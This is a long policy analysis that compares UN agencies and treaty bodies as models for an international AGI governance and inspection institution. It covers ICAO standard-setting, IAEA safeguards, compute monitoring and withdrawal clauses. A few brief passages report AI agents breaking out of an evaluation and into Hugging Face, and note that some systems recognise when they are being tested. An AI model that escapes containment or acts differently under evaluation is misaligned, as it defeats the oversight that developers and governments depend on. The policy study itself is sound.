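The outcome on the mandate is only partly public. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 states attended the conference and 158 signed its formal texts, the Final Acts, but that only authorised users can open the provisional version. The public summaries still refer to artificial intelligence, which suggests that the American proposal to change the name failed. Readers cannot tell from them whether the proposed ban on governance work survived in some form.

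ITU members can extend the agency's work when they see a connection with radio. In Doha they passed its first resolution on lunar exploration, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026), because missions to the Moon need frequencies. AI governance has no similarly clear connection, and it is tied to an older dispute over how much say the ITU should have in running the internet. In 2012 that dispute split a conference on the telecommunication treaty, when 89 states signed the revised text and 55, including the United States, did not.

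The United States opposes a wider mandate for the ITU, but it values the agency enough to seek a seat on its Council. The ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American, and she won a second term in Doha with 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). American support might weaken if the ITU began to supervise American AI companies.

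### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's 1945 founding treaty gives it the broad purpose of promoting peace through education, science and culture. AI fits this purpose more easily than it fits the ITU's focus on telecommunications. Every member has one vote in UNESCO's General Conference, which meets every two years. The Conference can adopt non-binding recommendations by a simple majority and conventions, which bind the states that ratify them, by a two-thirds majority.

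In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference asked for a recommendation on the ethics of AI. A group of 24 experts wrote a draft in 2020, and a public consultation attracted more than 50,000 comments. Government experts negotiated the text in 2021, and UNESCO's 193 members adopted it that November. Two years is quick for a detailed text that nearly every state accepted, though states probably agreed more easily because it created no legal obligations.

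The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence contains values, principles and advice for fields such as health, education and the environment. Several of its principles would apply to AGI: humans should keep oversight of AI systems, a person or organisation should always be responsible for what a system does, and states should not leave life-and-death decisions to machines. It also opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but governments that run large surveillance systems, including China's, supported it, and UNESCO cannot compel them to change.

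To help states apply the text, UNESCO developed the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. By 2025 more than 70 countries had started or finished an assessment. The AGI panel wanted its proposed observatory to build on this method, but it measures countries and not AI systems. An assessment can reveal that a ministry has nobody who understands AI, but not whether a new model deceives its developers.

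### The American exit from UNESCO

The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the member states adopted the Recommendation. It had left at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until July 2023. Two years later the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026, objecting to UNESCO's focus on the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine as a member state.

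The financial damage is serious but manageable. The American contribution makes up 22 per cent of UNESCO's compulsory dues, but UNESCO put it at only about 8 per cent of its total budget in 2025, because the organisation also raises large voluntary contributions. The United States had previously stopped paying its dues in 2011, when Palestine joined, and UNESCO had to cut programmes and look for other donors.

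For an AGI body, losing the United States as a member matters more than losing its money. The United States has most of the world's known AI computing power, but it will have no vote in the General Conference and no general duty to cooperate with UNESCO. A future president could rejoin, as Joe Biden's administration did. But the country has decided to leave three times since 1984, and a body that must follow AI for decades would have trouble planning around that.

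UNESCO could still prepare a treaty on AGI. Its 2005 convention against doping in sport is a precedent. Governments promised to support the anti-doping system, but UNESCO does not test athletes, and the World Anti-Doping Agency, a separate foundation, writes the detailed code. The convention took effect in February 2007, less than 16 months after its adoption. An AGI convention could give legal backing to tests designed by a specialised technical body. The penalty would be harder to copy. Sports organisations can exclude an athlete from competition, but excluding a leading AI company from the world market would require the help of several powerful governments.

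### The Inter-Agency Working Group on AI

The ITU and UNESCO jointly lead the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which connects more than 60 UN entities. A committee of senior UN officials created the group, whose members are organisations rather than governments. It has produced ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI, a white paper on AI governance and, through several of its members, a public database of the UN's AI projects. States have begun to give it tasks, and in a 2025 resolution the General Assembly asked it to map the UN's training programmes on AI. The joint secretariat of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue also consulted other UN bodies through the group.

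It can therefore collect information, agree common principles and find experts across the UN. Like ODET, it cannot order an agency to drop a project or give up part of its budget. The ITU's yearly catalogue listed 406 AI projects across the UN in 2024 and 729 in 2025. Better reporting may explain some of the increase, but the figures show little sign that coordination has reduced the number of separate projects.

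Agencies also have reasons to compete. AI attracts donors and attention at a time of budget cuts, and the ITU's secretariat justified its request for 1 million francs partly by the need to "reinforce ITU's leadership in AI". It also praised AI for Good, in its report to the Council, for raising the agency's visibility. None of this is improper, but an agency that benefits from being seen as the leader on AI has little reason to hand the subject to another agency.

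For AGI, the group could usefully agree on how UN bodies report incidents with the AI agents they use. It could also give a new AGI body quick access to specialists in health, aviation or nuclear security. It would not replace that body, because it includes no governments and has no authority over companies.

### Could either agency evaluate a frontier model?

Neither agency appears to have a team that could test whether an AI system tries to evade its controls. The ITU's review identified more than 40 "AI curators" among its staff, but they work on the AI for Good programme. Its shared computing platform helps researchers and officials experiment with AI that follows ITU standards. The ITU's closest work to model evaluation is a planned benchmark for generative AI in telecommunications, which would measure how well a model does network tasks. UNESCO's strengths are in law, ethics and social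 science. It can ask good questions about a system's effects on people, but would need outside engineers to test the system for evasion.

| Task | ITU's AI work | UNESCO's AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Reports on AI uses and national readiness | Readiness assessments of countries |
| Convening states | AI for Good; support for the Global Dialogue | Forums on AI ethics; support for the Global Dialogue |
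| Setting standards | Voluntary technical standards | A voluntary ethical recommendation |
| Certifying systems | No certificates for frontier models | No certificates for frontier models |
| Inspecting and enforcing | No inspections of AI developers | No inspections of AI developers |

Hiring could close part of this gap, but both agencies use the UN's common pay system, so they would struggle about as much as ODET to compete with AI companies for staff. The ITU is slightly better placed because it already persuades companies to lend their engineers for technical work. Those engineers could help write a test, but they should not decide whether their employer has passed it.

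The professional outlook of each agency's experts is a less visible obstacle. Telecommunication experts usually ask whether systems connect and work reliably, and a dangerous AI agent might do both. Ethics specialists tend to ask whether people use a system fairly and responsibly, which is less helpful if the system no longer follows anyone's instructions. Both fields are relevant to AGI, but loss of control could easily be a secondary concern in either agency.

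### How much an existing treaty would save

Using an existing agency for research, meetings and voluntary standards would save states a lot of work, because it already has members, buildings, hiring rules and a governing body. The ITU could add agent security to its standards programme without changing its constitution, and UNESCO could write a new recommendation on AGI. But even modest decisions can be slow. In 2025, an ITU resolution on technical assistance with AI for poorer countries took more than ten days of negotiation and 12 formal sessions, according to *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*.

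Most of the saving disappears if states want compulsory inspections, because neither agency's treaty gives it the right to enter an AI laboratory. An amendment to the ITU constitution needs the support of two thirds of the delegations at a plenipotentiary conference and binds only states that ratify it. The next regular conference is due in 2030. Two thirds of the members could request an extraordinary one earlier, but a coalition that large could probably start negotiating a new treaty just as soon.

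A new treaty would also keep AGI apart from unrelated disputes, which are hard to avoid in an agency with nearly 200 members and a long history. Some governments might accept inspections of AI laboratories but vote against an ITU amendment for fear that others would use the amendment process to expand the agency's control of the internet. At UNESCO, a vote on AGI could get caught up in disputes over Palestine or human rights.

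The two agencies could instead run a joint programme on voluntary AGI standards, with the ITU responsible for technical tests and UNESCO for human oversight and accountability. The UN's food and health agencies have jointly run the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards, since the early 1960s. Its standards are voluntary, but they gained legal weight in 1995, when a World Trade Organization agreement took effect under which national food rules based on them are presumed acceptable. An AGI standard could gain legal weight in the same way if a later treaty referred to it, so engineers could start writing the standard before diplomats agreed on a treaty.

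## ICAO and the IAEA, founded by their own treaties

A new treaty would avoid the limits of the ITU and UNESCO treaties, but states would have to negotiate all of its terms and then wait for enough governments to ratify it. As precedents, advocates of an AI agency most often cite the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets rules for international flights, and the IAEA, which promotes nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons.

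American and British internationalists tried to put aviation, and later atomic energy, under international control, according to Waqar Zaidi's history, which Chesterman (2025) reviews in *Silicon Sovereigns*. Some wanted an international air force to keep the peace. The plans failed, and states settled for more modest oversight of civil aviation through ICAO and of nuclear energy through the IAEA. Proposals for joint control of AGI may well end in similarly modest oversight.

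### How ICAO sets standards

Delegates met in Chicago in November 1944, and 52 states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation on 7 December. The Soviet Union did not attend and joined only in 1970, so ICAO worked for more than two decades without one of the two superpowers. It now has 193 members.

Each member has one vote in ICAO's Assembly, which approves the budget and elects the Council. The Council appoints the secretary general, adopts standards and decides disputes. Under the convention (United Nations, 1948), the Assembly must give adequate representation on the Council to states of chief importance in air transport, states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and every major region. These groups currently hold 10, 12 and 14 of the Council's 36 seats, according to ICAO's *Council States 2025-2028*. The United States and China are both in the first group.

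A leading state can still lose its seat, as Russia did after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It failed to regain one in 2025, as Ukrinform's *Russia fails to win back seat on ICAO governing council* reported. An AGI body with a similar group for leading AI states would almost certainly seat the United States and China at first. But both might stay out if a majority of other members could later vote them off the board.

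The convention also bars state representatives on the Council from working with an international airline or having a financial interest in one. An AGI body would need a similar rule, because many of the people who understand frontier systems work for the companies it would supervise.

ICAO's standards are annexes to the convention. The Council adopts them as follows:

1. A commission of aviation experts, whom the Council appoints from states' nominees, recommends a text.
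2. Two thirds of the Council vote for it, which now means 24 states.
3. The Council sends the text to all members. It takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of members register their disapproval.
4. A state that cannot or will not comply tells ICAO how its own rules differ, and the Council informs the other members.

ICAO counts silence as consent, so it can change its rules without asking 193 parliaments to ratify each change. Once 24 states had adopted a standard, 97 would have to object to stop it. ICAO has issued more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices this way and describes all of them as the product of consensus.

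Preparing a standard takes longer. According to ICAO, a new standard typically takes about two years from the first proposal. That would be far too long for a test of frontier AI models, but the convention does not require it. An AGI treaty could copy the vote and the three-month period while letting experts propose urgent standards much faster.

The opt-out is harder to copy. It probably helps explain why governments let a small Council write rules for everyone, and it keeps deviations public. Panama wanted even more freedom, and signed the convention with a statement that it understood the annexes to be only recommendations. A state that opts out of an aviation rule mainly endangers people who fly on its aircraft or live beneath their routes, but a state that opted out of a rule on containing AGI might endanger people in every other country. An AGI treaty could allow opt-outs from, say,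 reporting formats and technical procedures, but not from its central limits.

A state can also leave the convention on one year's notice. If it declares a national emergency and notifies the Council, the convention no longer restricts its freedom of action. A government that saw AGI as a matter of national survival would be tempted to use an emergency clause like this just when other states most wanted it to comply.

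### Audits and the loss of routes

The convention sets some penalties. If an aircraft or a pilot falls short of a standard, the certificate or licence must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft or pilot may not enter another country without its permission. If an airline defies a final ruling in a dispute, all members must close their airspace to it. A state that defaults on its obligations in a dispute loses its vote.

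In practice, governments rely more on audits and on their own power to refuse landing rights. Since 1999 ICAO has audited the national authorities that supervise airlines, rather than the airlines themselves. The United States and the European Union make their own assessments and restrict carriers from countries with weak supervision. In 2015, after ICAO's auditors found serious failings in Thailand's aviation authority, Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. The threat of losing routes gave Thailand a strong commercial reason to repair its system, without any order from the Security Council.

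Ho and colleagues suggest that states could similarly restrict imports of AI from countries that an international body had not certified. Their comparison with ICAO is slightly inaccurate, since ICAO audits countries but does not certify them, and each government decides whom to admit. Import restrictions could still be a powerful incentive. An American or Chinese developer that wanted customers in Europe, India and Japan might accept outside audits even if its own government disliked them.

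But officials can stop an airliner when it lands, while anyone can copy an openly released model. A company can also keep its most powerful system for internal use, where an import ban does not affect it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so a market-access rule would not have applied to them.

ICAO's finances show another advantage of a separate treaty. While the UN Secretariat was cutting posts, ICAO's Council recommended a one-off 6 per cent increase in members' dues for 2026–2028, mainly for safety and security. ICAO's *Budget of the Organization* (2025) includes the increase in the approved safety budget. The draft budget, in ICAO (2025), came to 376.6 million Canadian dollars over the three years, or about 90 million US dollars a year, more than 50 times the regular budget that Guterres proposed for ODET in 2026. ICAO also receives gifts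 worth about 15 million Canadian dollars a year, free staff services worth 10 million, and the use of premises worth 28 million.

ICAO's Assembly sets the organisation's budget without needing approval from the UN's Fifth Committee, and it can suspend the vote of a member that does not pay within a reasonable time. An AGI agency founded by its own treaty would also be independent of the UN's budget disputes, but it would have no other source of money if its members cut their dues.

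### From a speech in 1953 to an agency in 1957

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly. Governments would give it some of their nuclear material, which it would store and distribute for medicine, farming and electricity. After almost three years of negotiation, a conference of 81 states adopted the IAEA's founding treaty, its statute, in October 1956. It took effect on 29 July 1957.

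The IAEA's statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. A similar clause in an AGI treaty would prevent the agency from opening until some of the states it most needed to supervise had joined. It would also let those states delay the treaty by holding off ratification.

Eisenhower's nuclear bank never worked as he had hoped, but the broader exchange lasted. States receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and promise not to use it for weapons. Advocates of a UN body on AGI would need something comparable to offer countries without frontier laboratories, perhaps computing power or access to models that have passed safety tests. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility but warn that sharing general-purpose models could spread dangerous capabilities.

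The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 seats. The outgoing Board fills 13 of them with states that are among the most advanced in nuclear technology, either worldwide or in their region. The General Conference, where every member has one vote, elects the other 22. A leading nuclear state's seat is therefore much safer than a leading aviation state's seat at ICAO. The United States and China would probably insist on a similar arrangement at an AGI agency, although other governments might call it a privilege for the states that created the problem.

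The Board appoints the IAEA's director general, with the General Conference's approval. It also approves inspection agreements and decides whether a state has broken one. When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who informs the Board. The Board then reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, which also receives a report from the agency every year. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance from the offender, but binding sanctions are a matter for the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them.

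The IAEA now employs about 2,500 people and has a regular budget of more than €400 million a year, more than a third of which pays for verification. An AGI inspectorate might need fewer inspectors, since there are fewer large AI developers than nuclear sites, but it would have to pay AI engineers much more and buy computing power.

### Why serious inspection took longer

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors could check only projects that the agency had helped and sites that governments had agreed to place under its supervision. A member state could keep the rest of its nuclear programme closed.

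The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection, known as safeguards, of all their nuclear material. Each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, and the UN AI Advisory Body counted 182 states that had done so.

Even these agreements had a large gap, because inspectors mainly checked the material that a government had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had secretly been developing nuclear weapons while submitting to inspections at other sites. The IAEA's Board responded in 1997 with a model for an additional protocol, under which a state provides more information and gives inspectors wider access, including to some undeclared places. These are the agency's strongest routine powers, but they came 40 years after its statute and apply only in the states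 that have chosen to bring a protocol into force, about 140 so far.

The non-proliferation treaty also leaves out some important programmes. It recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to accept comprehensive safeguards, although all five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

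Exempting the leading powers would be a much worse flaw in an AGI treaty. If the United States and China were exempt because they already had the most powerful systems, inspectors could inspect only the roughly one tenth of known AI computing power that lies elsewhere. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" therefore want a general right to inspect the strongest states' programmes, which the IAEA has never had.

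Founders could still begin with modest powers and add protocols later, as nuclear diplomats did. A modest treaty is easier to ratify, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme shows that a shock can persuade governments to accept stricter checks. But governments may not have decades to do this with AGI. If the first agreement covered only reporting and standards, it should at least specify when members would begin negotiating inspections.

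### What an inspector could count

Nuclear inspectors can work like auditors because they track a physical material. A state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare the accounts with operating records, weigh containers, take samples, and attach seals and cameras to detect any removal between visits. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, allowing for losses in production. Inspectors use this figure to judge whether a discrepancy is large enough to matter.

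There is no equivalent amount of dangerous AI. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief can copy it without reducing the owner's stock. Chesterman adds that "artificial intelligence" is a vague term for tools with very wide uses, while nuclear energy relies on defined techniques and scarce materials. An atomic bomb is expensive to build and difficult to hide, and he expects AI weapons to be neither. The UN AI Advisory Body makes almost the same comparison, but this is not independent support, because Chesterman was its principal researcher when it drafted its report.

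He also points out that companies, not governments, build most advanced AI. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. He thinks organisations like the UN are poorly suited to working with private companies and often strongly oppose their direct participation. This is a less serious objection than easy copying. It affects how a body should involve developers, but it does not rule out inspection. Private companies run many nuclear power stations and chemical plants, and international inspectors visit them because the host governments have agreed by treaty to let them in.

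The best reply is that inspectors could monitor the computers instead of the models. Developers train frontier systems on very many specialised chips, in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Ho and colleagues point out that a few countries dominate the chip supply chain and cloud computing. They discuss finding and inspecting large data centres, partly on the model of nuclear safeguards, and suggest that automated monitoring could examine a major training run without revealing the developer's secrets.

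Such a system could borrow several steps from the IAEA. States would declare their large data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would compare those declarations with manufacturers' sales records and the sites' electricity use, and count a random sample of chips. Secure devices in the data centre could record how many chips worked together and for how long, so inspectors could detect a training run above an agreed size. Computing power is so concentrated that the consent of two governments would cover most of the known capacity, though not any hidden clusters.

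The method would become less reliable over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need 100 of the same chips in four years. Inspectors could lower their threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more sites, including ones that do ordinary commercial work. The newest systems would presumably still appear first in the largest data centres, so monitoring would give states some time to study and prepare for a new capability before it became widely available, but could not contain it indefinitely.

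Counting chips also reveals little about a system's behaviour. An inspector who checked only the size of OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation might have found nothing wrong until the agents broke out. A treaty on AGI would need independent tests of models as well as checks on data centres, but the Scientific Panel has found that some systems can recognise when they are being tested. Inspectors could probably verify a limit on the size of training runs with more confidence than a promise that a model is safe.

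Negotiators would also have to protect military and commercial secrets. Ho and colleagues note that verification of the chemical weapons ban was difficult to negotiate, and that similar efforts for biological weapons failed. Biological weapons may be the closer precedent for AI, because samples can multiply as files can, much of the equipment has civilian uses, and a small laboratory may be enough to cause great harm. The main reason to think AI verification could do better is that training a frontier model still takes far more visible infrastructure than a small laboratory.

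### Where the academic designs would sit

Three of the best-known designs for an international AI institution differ more in their tasks than in their names. None specifies a place in the UN system, so the placements below are inferences from the tasks and models each work describes.

| Design | Main tasks | Placement it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Chesterman's International AI Agency | Spread the benefits of AI and prevent its most dangerous uses, on the model of the IAEA | A related organisation with its own treaty |
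| Ho and colleagues' Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on opportunities and risks | An organ of the General Assembly, or a separate expert panel |
| Ho and colleagues' Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | A specialised agency if it works like ICAO; a related organisation if it inspects like the IAEA |
| Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give more countries access | A partnership of governments and companies, outside the UN |
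| Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project | Give researchers computing power and models for safety work | A joint research organisation, like the physics laboratory CERN, outside the UN |
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith's International AI Organization | Draft voluntary standards first and perhaps binding rules later | An informal body first, then possibly a treaty agency; or an existing body such as UNESCO |

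Chesterman argued for his agency in 2021. By 2025 he was more doubtful, writing that there was no political appetite for anything nearly as elaborate as the IAEA. He cited the UN AI Advisory Body for this, so the 22 leaders' call of September 2026 weakens his claim and the body's.

Ho and colleagues divide the work among four institutions, which fits the legal differences between placements better than a single large agency would. The General Assembly has already created something close to their commission in the Scientific Panel. Their governance organisation is the one that would need a treaty, at least if it were to monitor anyone without asking for consent each time. Ho and colleagues leave open whether states should create new institutions or adapt existing ones. They suggest that a small group of frontier or like-minded states might have to deal with urgent risks first, although this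 could make it harder to bring in other countries later.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) make the case for an informal start in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*. They compare formal and informal institutions on six points, including how far members bind themselves, how much authority they hand over, how much information they share and how quickly they can agree. They argue that violations of AI rules would be hard to detect and that states would have strong motives to cheat, which calls for binding rules and a strong central body. But in 2020 governments did not agree on what to regulate and were unlikely to share sensitive information or give up much control, which favours starting informally.

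Erdélyi and Goldsmith therefore recommend an informal organisation in a neutral country. It would issue guidelines and standards while governments learned to work together, and states could make it more formal later. They are also willing to give the role to an existing body, because adding another might create more competition. Their candidates included UNESCO and the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which would first have to find a way to represent countries outside the OECD.

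Much of this informal stage has now taken place. States have adopted UNESCO's recommendation, appointed the Scientific Panel and held the first Global Dialogue. By Erdélyi and Goldsmith's own reasoning, a binding agreement should depend on whether this work has produced enough consensus about its purpose and membership, which it has not yet done for AGI. One of their examples of an informal arrangement that became formal is also discouraging, because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade dates from 1947 and governments did not replace it with the World Trade Organization until 1995.

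### A provisional body while states ratify

The delegates in Chicago expected slow ratification, so they also signed an agreement for a temporary organisation. ICAO and the IAEA took a similar amount of time to become fully operational, but ICAO spent most of it waiting for ratifications, while the IAEA spent most of it negotiating.

| Step | ICAO | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations begin or a leader makes the proposal | 1 November 1944 | 8 December 1953 |
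| States adopt the treaty | 7 December 1944 | 23 October 1956 |
| A temporary body starts work | 6 June 1945 | October 1956 |
| The treaty takes effect | 4 April 1947 | 29 July 1957 |
| Time from adoption to effect | Almost 28 months | About 9 months |
| Formal link to the UN | October 1947 | November 1957 |

The convention needed 26 ratifications. By the end of 1946 only 14 states had ratified, but another 12 did so between 6 February and 5 March 1947. The constitution that made UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, a specialised agency took longer to enter into force, about six years, even though the organisation already existed.

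The *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* gave the Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization an assembly with one vote per state and a council of up to 21 members, much like those of the permanent organisation. Members advanced money for the first expenses and shared the later costs. The provisional organisation was "technical and advisory". It could recommend standards but not adopt them under the convention. Its council could arbitrate a dispute only if all the parties asked, whereas under the permanent convention any state concerned can bring a dispute to the Council.

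These limited powers were still useful. In November 1946, more than four months before the convention took effect, the provisional body's radio experts recommended an American landing system and a set of radio navigation aids as world standards, according to the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The permanent organisation then took over the provisional body's records and property.

The IAEA's preparatory commission had a smaller job. Its 18 member states organised the first General Conference, helped set up the Board and prepared the agency's early work. It did not run a trial inspection system, which would have been difficult before states had agreed on what inspectors could examine.

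A provisional AGI body could follow the aviation model. Governments that had signed the treaty could pay for it to collect incident reports, recruit evaluators and draft technical standards. It could also rehearse inspections in countries that volunteered, and test chip counts and monitoring devices before anyone had to rely on them. The rehearsals might also help with ratification by showing hesitant governments what an inspection would reveal about their companies.

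A temporary body could not require anything of a state that had declined to take part. Governments might also become comfortable with it and stop pressing for the treaty. The preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban has built a working network to detect explosions, but its treaty is still not in force. The aviation agreement reduced this risk by limiting the provisional period to three years. A similar deadline would force governments to decide on an AGI treaty, but if they missed it, they might lose the temporary body as well as the treaty.

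American support also helps explain why both agencies started so quickly. The United States convened the Chicago conference and proposed the IAEA. An AGI treaty could take effect without the United States, as the aviation convention did without the Soviet Union, and a provisional body could at least keep a place open for a later American government. But until the United States joined, inspectors would have no treaty right to enter its data centres.

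## UNIDO and UNEP, one that became an agency and one that did not

States could create a small AGI body under the General Assembly without waiting for a treaty, then turn it into an agency once they trust it. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) took this route. The Assembly created it in 1966, and it became a specialised agency in 1985. The Assembly created the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in 1972, and it is still an Assembly organ, although France and other European governments campaigned for years to make it an agency.

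### How UNIDO became an agency

The Assembly founded UNIDO by resolution on 17 November 1966 as an autonomous organisation within the UN. It has been based in Vienna since 1967, according to Vindobona's *Six Decades Working Toward a Fair Global Economy* (2026). The Secretary-General nominated its first head, and the UN's regular budget paid for its administration.

In March 1975, at a conference in Lima, governments recommended converting UNIDO into a specialised agency. A United Nations document from that year records that the Economic and Social Council had a draft constitution by July and sent it to the Assembly. The Assembly endorsed the conversion at a special session a few weeks later. But negotiators did not agree on a final text until 8 April 1979, and the constitution took effect only on 21 June 1985.

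Waiting for the required ratifications took up only part of the last six years. The constitution needed 80, and the United Nations treaty record shows that more than 80 states had ratified by the end of 1982. However, 80 of them also had to consult one another and notify the Secretary-General that they agreed to bring it into force. Several of the largest contributors had not yet ratified. West Germany, Britain, Canada and the United States did so during 1983, Italy in March 1985 and the Soviet Union that May. Dozens of governments then sent their notifications on the same day, 10 June 1985. In effect, the clause let the early members delay the agency until the states that would pay for most of it had joined.

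The Soviet Union and its allies had set conditions. Under a deal the Assembly confirmed in December 1984, one of the deputy director-general posts went to the socialist countries. The Soviet government also declared that UNIDO should not spend money on projects that could help foreign private capital enter developing countries. The United States had difficulty with the constitution's first article, which commits UNIDO to helping establish a "new international economic order", the name developing countries gave in the 1970s to their demands for fairer terms of trade and more control over foreign companies. It ratified with a statement that the phrase had "no fixed meaning".

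The two superpowers so joined the same agency with incompatible ideas of its purpose. Negotiators on AGI could easily create the same problem with a phrase like "human control", which one government might read as a technical safety test and another as a reason to keep AI under state supervision. Vague wording makes a treaty easier to ratify, but members may later conclude that the agency is not doing what they joined it for.

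One clear benefit of starting under the Assembly was that UNIDO could keep working during the ten years of negotiation and ratification. A United Nations draft resolution of 1979 provided for the old organisation's board to carry on until the agency was ready. A provisional body like the one for aviation can also bridge the gap, but only once states have agreed on a treaty, and UNIDO had been running for nearly a decade before they began to discuss one.

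Members also gained control over the organisation, which no longer had to ask the UN's Fifth Committee for posts. Under the constitution, reprinted by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Constitution of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization* (2026), each member has one vote in a General Conference. The Conference approves the budget and appoints the director-general on the recommendation of a 53-member board.

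### Twelve countries leave

A UNIDO member that gives notice of withdrawal keeps paying its dues and leaves on the last day of the following fiscal year. Withdrawal can take as little as 12 months, as it did for Portugal, which gave notice on 31 December 2013 and left on 31 December 2014.

| Left at the end of | Countries |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Australia, which rejoined in 1992 |
| 1993 | Canada |
| 1996 | United States |
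| 1997 | Australia, for the second time |
| 2012 | Britain, which rejoined in November 2026, and Lithuania |
| 2013 | New Zealand |
| 2014 | France and Portugal |
| 2015 | Belgium |
| 2016 | Denmark and Greece |
| 2017 | Slovakia |

The American exit did the most damage. UNIDO's budget for 1996 and 1997 was $187 million. The United States had paid a quarter of the compulsory dues and left halfway through that period, so UNIDO lost 12.5 per cent of those dues over the two years, according to SUNS (1996), a news service on trade and development. UNIDO's director-general at the time, Mauricio de María y Campos, hoped it would "be able to do more with less".

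The next budget was 20 per cent smaller, and UNIDO had to abolish posts and let staff go (UNIDO, 2006). The business plan behind the cut, in UNIDO (2014), gives changes in membership as one reason for it. Business Standard reported in 1997 that UNIDO would lose 120 of its roughly 750 staff and three of its six most senior managers. In UNIDO's *Annual Report 1998*, the new director-general recalled that prominent donors had been leaving, or thinking of it, even after earlier budget reductions and "draconian staff cuts".

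When a member leaves an agency, the others must pay more or accept a smaller budget. UNIDO bases its dues on the UN scale, adjusted so that the remaining members cover the whole budget. After the United States left, the European Union's members were due to pay 49 per cent of the budget and Japan 26 per cent. This made UNIDO even more dependent on the Europeans, and eight countries then in the EU left UNIDO between 2012 and 2017.

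A state that leaves a UN agency still owes its unpaid dues, but the agency has little means of collecting them. The United States owed UNIDO $40 million in early 1996. *The U.S. Should Not Rejoin the United Nations Industrial Development Organization*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reports that UNIDO put the debt at €69.1 million years later. Under UNIDO's constitution, a member that is two years behind on its dues loses its vote, but this penalty has no effect on a country that has already left.

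An Assembly organ's funding has better legal protection. In January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to withdraw from dozens of international bodies. UNN's *US withdrawal from dozens of international organizations*, citing Reuters, reported that the list included 31 UN bodies, most of them funded from the UN's regular budget. The United Nations' *UN's 'responsibility to deliver' will not waver* (2026) quotes the Secretary-General's spokesman as replying that regular-budget dues remain a legal obligation for every member state. The United States can stop attending such a body's meetings but still owes its share of the costs. This protection is weaker in practice while the United States is not paying in full, but the threat of losing their vote matters more to most governments in the Assembly than at UNIDO.

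### Did agency status cause the exits?

UNIDO's constitution allowed countries to leave, but it was not the reason they gave for leaving. Britain's 2011 aid review found no evidence that UNIDO had a significant impact on global poverty, and criticised its financial management and weak reporting of results. The Heritage Foundation, which opposes UNIDO, quotes the review approvingly, but the British government explains its decision to leave in much the same way. A General Assembly organ with the same weaknesses would probably have lost donations too, though not compulsory dues.

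The departures worried UNIDO's other members. By June 2016 the Group of 77 was calling them "unprecedented", according to Inter Press Service's *Western Nations, Blaming Cash Crunch, Pull out of UNIDO* (2016). Diplomats in Vienna told Jaura (2016) that Brazil and eight to ten other developing countries might follow, which could have left UNIDO with fewer than 160 members by 2019. Membership did not fall that far. Brazil stayed, and with Britain's return UNIDO has 174 members. But several countries that have joined since 2015, such as Kiribati, Palau and the Marshall Islands, are far too small for their dues to replace those of France or the United States.

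Britain's return suggests that the threat of leaving can improve an organisation. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Constitution of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization* credits UNIDO with material reforms since 2012, including better management and budgeting. Britain's case also shows how well a state can manage outside the organisation. As a non-member, Britain had no vote and could not sit on the board, but it committed £125 million to UNIDO projects of its own choosing, on clean energy and cutting industrial emissions. It also negotiated favourable terms for rejoining, under which its dues will require no new government spending until at least April 2030.

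A development agency can survive losing members. Those that remain run fewer projects, and the absent state does no harm by staying away. An AGI inspectorate would be much worse off, because it could no longer inspect the departing state's laboratories. If the treaty copied UNIDO's notice period, a government could give notice in December and be free of inspections a year later, perhaps just as its developers were close to a system that other countries feared. Meanwhile, it could keep paying for safety research it liked, as Britain paid for clean energy, and present this as cooperation.

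### Why UNEP stayed under the Assembly

The Assembly created UNEP by resolution on 15 December 1972. For the next 40 years a Governing Council of 58 states oversaw it, and most of its money came from voluntary contributions. Supporters of making UNEP a specialised agency wanted to change both. An agency would have given every member a vote and could have charged compulsory dues.

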